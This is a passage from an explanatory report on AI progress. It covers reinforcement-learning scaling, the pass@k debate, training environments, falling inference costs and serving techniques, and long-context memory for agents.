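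So reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer reasoning does for the same gain. Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Estimates by Andy Jones and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson suggest that matching the gain from one such step by using more compute per answer takes a 1,000-fold increase. That is three tenfold increases, so reinforcement learning would need six, or a millionfold increase.

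The early gains were cheap because companies had been spending so little on reinforcement learning. The table shows what another tenfold increase does to total training compute, assuming the pretraining stays the same:

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% (Ord's illustration for o1) | 1.09× |
| 3.75% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as Khatri and colleagues cite it) | 1.3× |
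| 10% (DeepSeek says V3.2 exceeded this) | 1.8× |
| 100% (Grok 4, as Ord reads a chart from xAI) | 5.5× |

Beyond that last row, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total cost nearly tenfold. In November 2025, Ord expected that companies might get another jump or two from 10 or 100 times more, and that cheap scaling would then end. A millionfold increase on Grok 4 would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each.

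The table's arithmetic is hard to dispute. A company whose reinforcement learning already costs as much as its pretraining can't repeat the growth of 2024 and 2025. The millionfold figure is much less certain, partly because Jones studied programs that play board games, which may be a poor guide to language models. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as longer reasoning, instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 32,000-fold. Ord also supports his ratio by comparing o3 with GPT-5, but he has to assume that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the amount.

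Ord's calculation also extrapolates from existing methods, and companies have a strong incentive to find better ones. Khatri and colleagues got higher scores from the same compute by combining known techniques, and their larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the compute. Better pretraining can therefore make reinforcement learning more productive. Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and he concluded that longer reasoning was the main remaining way to improve models. The fall in OpenAI's base-model loss in 2026 weakens that conclusion, but it doesn't change his estimate of how slowly reinforcement learning improves a given model.

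The S-curve also covers a much narrower range of compute than Ord's line. With B at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the achievable gain takes only four times the compute, and the curve flattens soon after, yet OpenAI's scores kept rising over a 10,000-fold range. One possible reason is that OpenAI moved to better base models, longer answers and new tasks before each curve flattened. If so, the steady rise took a lot of research as well as compute, and gains would have slowed much sooner if OpenAI had only added compute to an unchanged recipe.

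### Does it create new ability?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches models anything they couldn't already do. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A made-up test with two problems shows how more training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

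| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to somebody who asks once, but it no longer finds a solution that the base model could find with enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. This held in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

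Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In programming, passing every test by chance is nearly impossible. The researchers also found that the base model already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained model's reasoning, whereas distillation from a stronger model added new patterns. This agrees with Raschka's view that post-training gives a model access to knowledge it acquired in pretraining.

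The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL claimed that long enough training lets a model solve some problems that the base model failed despite extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) says the clearest gains were on tasks that the base model did badly, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters. The same paper also reports training a model in stages until it solved every problem in an artificial family designed to require new strategies.

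Later experiments suggest that both sides' observations were real. Cheng and colleagues usually found lower pass@1024 after training, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found changes in both directions, which a single average can hide. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had sometimes solved were no longer solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends protecting problems that the base model solves only rarely, and attributes most of its method's advantage to keeping them solvable.

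Reinforcement learning can make a problem solvable even if the model already had every skill the problem needs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by multiplying the chances of success at each step. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 12% of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability is mostly a matter of definition, but the model can now solve a problem that used to take an impractical number of attempts.

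*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary training has no successful attempts to reinforce on problems that are too hard, although those are the problems where new reasoning is most needed. A curriculum may get around this by starting with easier problems, so that harder ones come within reach later.

Studies of models' strategies and internals have been less convincing on this question. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from each model and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time, so many of these strategies may not be new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose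 link to reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The last two results are compatible, since a model might gain a few features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

For most users, the improvement in pass@1 matters most, because they ask once and can't easily tell which of 256 answers is right. The losses at large k matter more in fields such as formal mathematics, where software can pick out a correct proof from thousands of attempts. These losses could also slow further training, since a solution the model never produces can't earn a reward.

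### The supply of tasks

Reinforcement learning needs far fewer tasks than pretraining needs documents, because the model can attempt each one many times. Cheng and colleagues trained on 48,000 maths problems. Over 200 updates, each using 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, the model produced 1.6 million answers but went through the full set of problems only about twice.

However, a problem stops being useful for training once the model can reliably solve it. Khatri and colleagues reused about 52,000 problems over several passes and permanently removed any that the model solved at least 90% of the time. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the current model can solve only sometimes, and these get harder to write as the model improves. In maths, the developer may have to switch from problems written by teachers to problems written by research mathematicians.

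Training a model to act takes more preparation than training it only to answer. The developer needs an environment (such as a copy of a website or a software project), tasks, and a program that checks whether the model completed them. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes more than 1,800 generated environments with 85,000 prompts. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that companies wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts unless the data improved their best models.

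Generating environments automatically makes them much cheaper, but training a model on a thousand variations of an online shopping task may do little to improve its accounting. If training on one kind of task helps widely with others, a few thousand good environments may be enough. Otherwise, Ng is right that developers have to repeat the work for each field.

The evidence is mixed on whether gains in one domain transfer to others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task. The researchers think training makes a model favour certain strategies, which helps on tasks where those strategies work and hurts where they don't. On one programming problem,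 for example, the base model used three strategies across 16 answers, while the trained model used binary search every time.

Transfer to work that no program can check is even harder to measure. A model that has learned to test its own steps in algebra might also write a more careful legal opinion, but a higher maths score can't show that. To train on such work directly, developers need a way to grade it. One approach is to have an expert write a rubric of grading criteria and a language model grade each answer against it. Moonshot AI used a version of this for Kimi K2, in which the model graded its own answers, and kept improving the model's grading using tasks with checkable results.

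Specific criteria are probably harder to exploit than a single preference score. But the grader is also a learned proxy, so the true quality of the answers could rise and then fall, as it did for Gao and colleagues. A developer could test for this by saving copies of the model throughout training and having experts compare their answers without seeing the rubric. If the grader's scores kept rising after the experts' ratings stopped improving, further training against that rubric would be wasted or harmful.

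## Longer reasoning at run time and cheaper inference

Training on checkable rewards taught models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Every token of that reasoning adds to the cost of inference, the computation that runs a finished model. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but the cost of reasoning grows with use. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal gain takes more tokens than the last. Whether developers can afford to keep raising accuracy this way depends on how fast they can cut the cost of inference.

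### What another 19 points cost

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, plotted test scores against tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model that Anthropic released in February 2025. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the points lie close to a straight line when the token axis is logarithmic:

score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(tokens)

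The score rose by 28 percentage points as the reasoning became 30 times as long, so b is about 19 points per tenfold increase. If the model starts with 1,000 tokens, the first 19 points take 9,000 more tokens and the next 19 take 90,000 more. OpenAI's chart for o1 implies a steeper slope on AIME, about 30 points.

The line can't stay straight, because no score can exceed 100%. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord shows that such lines become S-curves over a wider range of compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens.

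Longer reasoning can stop helping early. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents on five software tasks at several levels of thinking effort. Given only the original bug report for one task, the agents solved it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% of the time at both high and maximum effort, so maximum effort used extra tokens without improving the result. With clearer, structured instructions, they solved the same task 99.6% of the time across all effort levels and no longer needed the longer reasoning.

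### Longer reasoning or more attempts

A developer can also spend the tokens on many separate attempts, and this produces a similar curve. Take a made-up test with equal numbers of problems that a model solves 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

From 10 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 24 points, although the model doesn't get better at a single attempt. Ord therefore warns that a straight line on a logarithmic chart can't show whether o1 reasons better or merely does the equivalent of trying again. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force.

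The table also holds only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this, but for many questions the usual substitute is to take the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. Voting therefore stops helping once there are enough attempts to identify the model's most common answer to every question. In a single long chain of reasoning, the model can still detect a mistake and use the earlier work to try a different approach.

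Parallel attempts save time, however. The futurist Ramez Naam cites the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics that OpenAI announced it had solved. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once during an 88-hour run. One agent working at the same speed would have needed a century to do as much. But we don't know what the last 9,000 agents contributed. Naam finds that scores often rise roughly with the logarithm of thinking time, while some results for groups of agents level off much sooner. He acknowledges that there is little data on large groups.

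### Ord's case and Epoch AI's reply

Ord asked how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every answer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had built it from. He credited training with the improvement the newer model showed when its answers were as long as the older model's, and longer reasoning with the rest. His other two tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and a mock version of AIME.

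| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain to training, because the new model did much better even with its reasoning switched off. Ord replies that, even then, the new model wrote out about twice as much working as the older one.

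These shares are more useful for predicting costs than for assigning credit, because the training taught the model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens. Removing the training would probably eliminate all 34 points on MATH, while removing the long reasoning would eliminate 28. Ord's data also cover only one pair of models from 2025, so they don't show how the split has changed since.

Token use can also rise for the harmless reason that models now complete larger tasks, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. Writing a whole program takes more tokens than fixing one line, just as it takes a person more hours. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably did not come from an unsustainable increase in inference.

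Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities often need long outputs, but argues that these abilities don't stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5–10× a year. At 10× a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

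Epoch AI also doubts the slopes that Ord read from OpenAI's o1 chart, because the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. On the main issue, though, the two sides are describing different customers. Ord worries about the high launch price, which customers pay if they always need the newest ability. Those who can wait a year pay far less.

### How developers make inference cheaper

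FlashAttention reduces the time a chip spends moving data. For 8,192 tokens, attention produces a table of 67 million scores in every head. A simple program writes this table to the chip's main memory and reads it back several times while the arithmetic units wait. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory beside those units. For each block it keeps only the total weight T and the weighted average o of the values, and then merges the blocks:

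o = (T₁·o₁ + T₂·o₂) / (T₁ + T₂)

The answer is the same as before, but the full table never goes to main memory. Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this apparently made some training set-ups three times as fast and sped up others by less. In 2024 a third version reportedly reached up to 75% of the theoretical maximum speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. From there, the attention calculation can get at most a third faster on that chip.

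Batching deals with idle arithmetic units during generation. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. To generate a token, the hardware has to read all 70 GB, which takes about 21 milliseconds at an H100's memory speed. The arithmetic would take only about 0.07 milliseconds. A provider therefore reads the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token for many users. But every user has a separate key-value cache, so

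memory read per token = W/B + c·n

where W is the size of the parameters, B the number of users in the batch, c the cache for each token of context and n the number of tokens in context. With a grouped-query design of 80 layers and eight key-value heads, c is about 0.33 MB:

| Tokens in context | Cache read for each new token | Most that batching can save |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 GB | about 210× |
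| 10,000 | 3.3 GB | 22× |
| 100,000 | 33 GB | 3× |

Long reasoning therefore makes batching much less effective, which is one reason developers work on attention designs with smaller caches. Agents are especially affected because they reread the same text at every step. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, 94% of the tokens at maximum effort were cached input that the model had already processed. Providers charge little for cached input, but it still made up 38% of the cost at Kimi K3's list prices.

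Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits, so the processor has less data to read. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 GB to 35 GB. In a simple version, each group of weights shares a scale, and the software stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. If the group also contains a weight of 7.0, the scale has to be 1.0, and 0.37 becomes 0. Engineers limit this error by using small groups and treating extreme values separately. Because a stored number needs at least one bit, a 4-bit model can shrink by at most another factor of four, and rounding errors are likely to make it unusable before then.

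In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the small model assigned probability q to a token and the large model assigns it p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens with a higher probability under the large model than under the small one. The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone.

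Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 0.8. Every pass yields at least one token, because the large model either replaces a rejected token or adds one after a fully accepted draft. With four drafted tokens, the average yield is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

The speed-up is smaller because drafting also takes time. If each drafted token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the results are:

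| Drafted tokens | Tokens per pass | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.2× |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.8× |
| 8 | 4.3 | 3.1× |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.7× |

Even an unlimited draft generated instantly would yield only five tokens per pass. Speculative decoding also increases the arithmetic, since the large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens. The extra work adds almost no time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but a large batch may already keep them busy. A provider can't simply multiply the savings from batching and speculative decoding, because both use the same spare capacity.

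Distillation lets a provider run a smaller model in place of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning alone brought its AIME score to 47%, while fine-tuning on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 brought it to 73%. R1 itself scored 80%. Epoch AI warns that there is probably a size below which a model can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however good its teacher. It also finds heavily distilled models more brittle and thinks they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so test scores may exaggerate the savings.

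### Why the price studies disagree

Estimates of how fast inference prices are falling range from a few percent a year to many hundredfold. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites one of the best-known estimates, from Stanford's AI Index. The price of a million tokens at GPT-3.5's level fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

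In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a broader estimate that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they looked for the cheapest model that reached each score on five tests of maths, science and games, counting both the tokens it used and the price of each token. OpenAI's o3 reached one score on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Within 18 months, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

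Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also multiplied token counts by prices, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5–10 a year among the models that offered the best value. They had so little data for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, that their result there is consistent with no fall in price.

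*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the price of equal capability changed from month to month, using a regression on 21,024 posted prices and a capability score for each model. Statistical agencies apply the same method to computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for equal capability fell about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Among the same models tracked over time, prices fell only 7% a year.

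| Study | What it tracks | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, as PYMNTS cites it | Price per token at GPT-3.5's level | 19× |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score, including tokens used | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models at a given score, including tokens used | 5–10× |
| Zhu | Price per token at equal capability, all models on sale | 1.7× |
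| Zhu | Price per token of the same models over time | 1.07× |

Estimates of how fast prices fall differ partly because they track different levels of ability. The price of a given level falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman found prices initially fell 66% a quarter (equivalent to 75× a year), slowing to 32% a quarter (4.7× a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found falls of 31× a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7× for the lowest. When Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above the typical capability of January 2025, its price fell about 1.6× a year. That is close to the slow end of Gundlach's range, so the two datasets may agree more closely than their headline figures do.

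Zhu's rate also depends heavily on the capability scores. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that developers might have trained on the test questions. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models but lowered the estimated fall in prices to about 29% a year. Half of the decline came in two months when cheap new models appeared, and Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026. All his prices are list prices, which exclude discounts.

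Zhu has no firm result on the price of a finished task, which is what users ultimately care about. He withdrew an earlier finding after revising the paper, and his new estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall. His token counts all date from the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether models used more or fewer tokens before then. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so he can neither confirm nor refute the 13-fold figure.

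### Hardware, competition and algorithms

A falling price may mean better chips, thinner profit margins or better methods. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate them using models whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can serve such a model, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. The gap between the trend for all models and the trend for open ones then gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition. After also dividing out a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, they attribute the rest to algorithms:

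| Source of the yearly price fall | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

"Algorithms" here includes better data and distillation. The GPQA Diamond estimate has a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8× and depends on counting only models that beat earlier ones on price or score. That filter is reasonable if buyers choose the best value, but it removes models that made no progress. Across all the open models in the sample, prices at a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, a smaller drop than better hardware alone should have produced.

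Some of the 3× attributed to algorithms may come from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues measured hardware by the cost of arithmetic, but generation often depends more on memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Our latest work* that the world's capacity to run agents grows 4.6× a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit computing capacity. If chips improve faster at running models than at arithmetic, the calculation counts part of that improvement as algorithmic progress.

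*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the figure of about 3× as agreeing with estimates of pretraining progress. Byrnes thinks the similarity is a coincidence, because training a model with less compute is a different achievement from running one with less compute.

### Does distillation explain most of the fall?

Byrnes is right that engineering for a particular set-up can yield only limited efficiency gains. He guesses that it might make a hasty first version 20 times as efficient, and that a gain of about 3× might still be available many months later. At 3× a year, engineers would use up the full 20× in less than three years, unless new chips gave them more to do.

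Zhu's data support part of Byrnes's other claim, that distillation explains most of the fall. The prices of existing models hardly changed in the months when the index fell most. If better serving software were driving the decline, those prices should have fallen too, unless providers kept the savings as profit. The index fell because of new models, chiefly small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, along with DeepSeek-R1. This fits distillation, but a small model can also improve through better training data or a better architecture, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of its smallest models' performance comes from distilling larger ones.

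The rapid early fall in prices also has more than one possible explanation. Developers can start distilling an ability as soon as a stronger model has it, but they can also charge extra until a competitor catches up. Emberson and Roodman suggest this scarcity premium as a possible explanation but did not test it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath example fits neither explanation well. GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much as o4-mini's, but the total cost fell because GPT-5.2 needed far fewer. New models clearly matter more than cheaper serving of old ones, but nobody has measured how much of their advantage comes from distillation.

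### When the gain is in cost

Falling costs can turn a logarithmic curve into steady progress. If the cost of reaching any given score falls by a factor g each year, the same budget buys b · log₁₀(g) more points each year. With b = 19, the slope from MATH, a 3× fall adds 9 points a year and a 10× fall adds 19. Zhu's 1.7× would add only 4. These gains occur only in the middle of the S-curve. Cheaper tokens don't help once a model has stopped benefiting from longer reasoning, or on problems it would fail at any length.

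Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3–18× a year, while the price of any given score fell. For example, if the price of a given score falls fivefold in a year and the cost of running the best model triples, the new best score costs 15 times as much as it now costs to match last year's best. Progress at the frontier has therefore relied on higher spending as well as falling prices.

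Progress depended more on higher spending in some subjects than in others. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant, the best-value models improved on GPQA Diamond at about half the usual rate. A score of 50% would rise to about 66% after a year at constant price, compared with about 79% at the usual rate. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, most of the improvement remained at constant price. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped more on those tests without directly raising the cost of running the model.

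Cheaper inference can also make models more capable later, because a model generates its own attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. A developer who halves the cost of an attempt can afford twice as many. The savings may not reach customers, however. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing capacity, particularly for agents that work with long texts, will push up the price of frontier models. But it also predicts that smaller models will improve fast enough that ordinary users will soon have the abilities of today's frontier models.

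## Context windows, memory and learning after deployment

An agent that works on one project for days produces far more text than it can take in at once, so its results depend on what it can recall as well as what it costs to run. People use the word "memory" for four mechanisms, and progress in one can leave the others unchanged.

| Mechanism | How long it lasts | What would show progress |
|---|---|---|
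| Facts stored in weights | Until the developer trains the model again | More questions answered without documents, at equal size and compute |
| Context window | One session | Accuracy that holds up as the input grows and the task stays equally hard |
| External notes and retrieval | As long as somebody keeps the files | A higher score for the same model when it has the files |
| Lasting change to weights after deployment | Permanently | New material learned and old abilities kept, over many updates |

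Suppose a user mentions that her company's financial year starts in July. The assistant can use this fact for the rest of the conversation because it is in the context window. If the assistant also writes the fact to a file, it can look it up next month, but the model's weights stay the same.

### How much text a model accepts

Advertised context windows grew almost 500-fold between 2020 and 2024, and most leading models have since stayed near a million tokens. GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens in 2020. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million in early 2024, and Meta advertised 10 million for Llama 4 in 2025, according to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Willison records that Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million that year. The reference list of *The Position Curse* (2026) gives 1,050,000 for GPT-5.5 and a million for Claude Opus 4.7. In March 2026 Anthropic dropped its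 surcharge for long inputs, while OpenAI and Google still charged more above 272,000 and 200,000 tokens respectively.

Developers usually train on shorter texts first and extend the context window afterwards. A common method is YaRN, which Bowen Peng and colleagues published in 2023. It adjusts rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates at different speeds. Chroma used YaRN to extend Qwen models from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, a factor of four. A pair that completes a turn every 100 tokens had turned more than 300 times within the original window, so training had covered all its angles and YaRN leaves its speed unchanged. A pair that needs 100,000 tokens for a turn had completed only a third of one. Without adjustment, it would make 1.3 turns by token 131,072 and pass through angles that never occurred in training, so YaRN slows it to a quarter of its speed. Pairs in between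 get a partial adjustment. YaRN also sharpens the attention weights slightly because attention is spread over more tokens.

### How well models use long inputs

Extending the context window doesn't guarantee that a model can use all of it. Chroma hid a sentence in essays or research papers and asked 18 models a question about it, at eight input lengths and 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the surrounding text grew, even though the sentence and the question stayed the same. It fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. Accuracy also fell when the text included a distractor, such as a sentence about writing advice from a college professor when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate. Four distractors lowered it further.

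Chroma also asked models 306 questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens. Every model did better when it received only the relevant extracts, about 300 tokens long. Chroma sells a database for retrieving such extracts, so it had a commercial interest in this result, but it published its code.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, concluded that input length itself reduces models' accuracy, even when they can find the relevant passage. They tested retrieval by asking models to recite the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of input, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recited it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, as often as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler added to lengthen the input was only spaces, and when the software prevented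 the model from attending to the filler.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for retrieval. The share of attention that goes to the relevant token is

e^s / (e^s + sum of e^(s_j) over all other tokens)

where s is its attention score and s_j are the others' scores. Suppose the relevant token scores 12 and 32,000 unrelated tokens score 0. The relevant token gets 84% of the attention. Three near-copies that also score 12 would reduce its share to 24%.

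Liu tested small models on statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." When 32,000 tokens of neutral text surrounded the statement, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 96% to 99% of questions correctly. When the surrounding text was made up of statements in the same format, accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Hiding the neutral text from the model, as Du and colleagues had done, lowered accuracy to about 50%. Hidden text leaves a gap in the position numbers that doesn't occur in training, so the hidden-text experiment is poor evidence that length lowers accuracy.

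However, Liu's test exaggerates the effect of competition. At 32,000 tokens, the competing text contained about 50 statements that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the question identified the original, so even a perfect reader could only guess. Chroma's distractors are better evidence because its questions had one right answer. Length may also matter more beyond the range Liu tested. In the example above, a million unrelated tokens would reduce the relevant token's share to 14% even without near-copies, unless the model gave that token a higher score. Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59% to 36%.

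Frontier models have improved quickly on OpenAI's MRCR, a harder retrieval test. Its version with eight "needles" contains eight similar requests in one long conversation, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the third. CodingFleet reproduces OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published the figures for the later models alongside GPT-6 Astra.

| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
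|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 was on sale by March 2026 and Astra came out in September, so the score at the longest lengths rose 60 points in about half a year, while the advertised window hardly changed. At those lengths, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.3%. OpenAI designed the test and may have trained its models on similar tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of long input.

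Models still have difficulty with long-context tasks that require more than finding a passage. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes the standard test, RULER, as largely saturated for frontier models, but not OOLONG-synth, which asks for totals across many items in a long document. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that frontier models did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed as the tasks got harder. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all of them did worse at the longer length. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things absent from the documents 3% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12% at 128,000. None of these studies tested Astra, so we don't know whether its gains on MRCR carry over to these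 tasks.

### Summaries, notes and search

Agents can also keep information outside the window. With compaction, the software has the model summarise its work when the window is nearly full, and the model continues from the summary. This is simple, but each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed, and later summaries can't restore them. An agent can instead write notes to a file, though it has to predict what it will need later. With retrieval, the software keeps the original text and the agent searches it. OpenAI now combines notes and retrieval in Codex, its programming tool, where Astra can keep notes across windows and search earlier windows.

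In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a searchable log of every action and its result helps an agent. They tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Every agent could run code and write notes, but only some had the log. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% on the 25 public games with the log and 24.0% without it. When the researchers cut the active context window from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent with the log did no worse, while the agent without it got steadily worse.

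The log was only useful with good search tools. An agent that could only open and read the log scored 23.1%. Adding keyword search raised this to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%, because the agent could write programs to check its theory of the game against everything that had happened. Deleting the agent's own notes after every call hardly changed the score when the agent had the log, but lowered it by about four points when the agent didn't.

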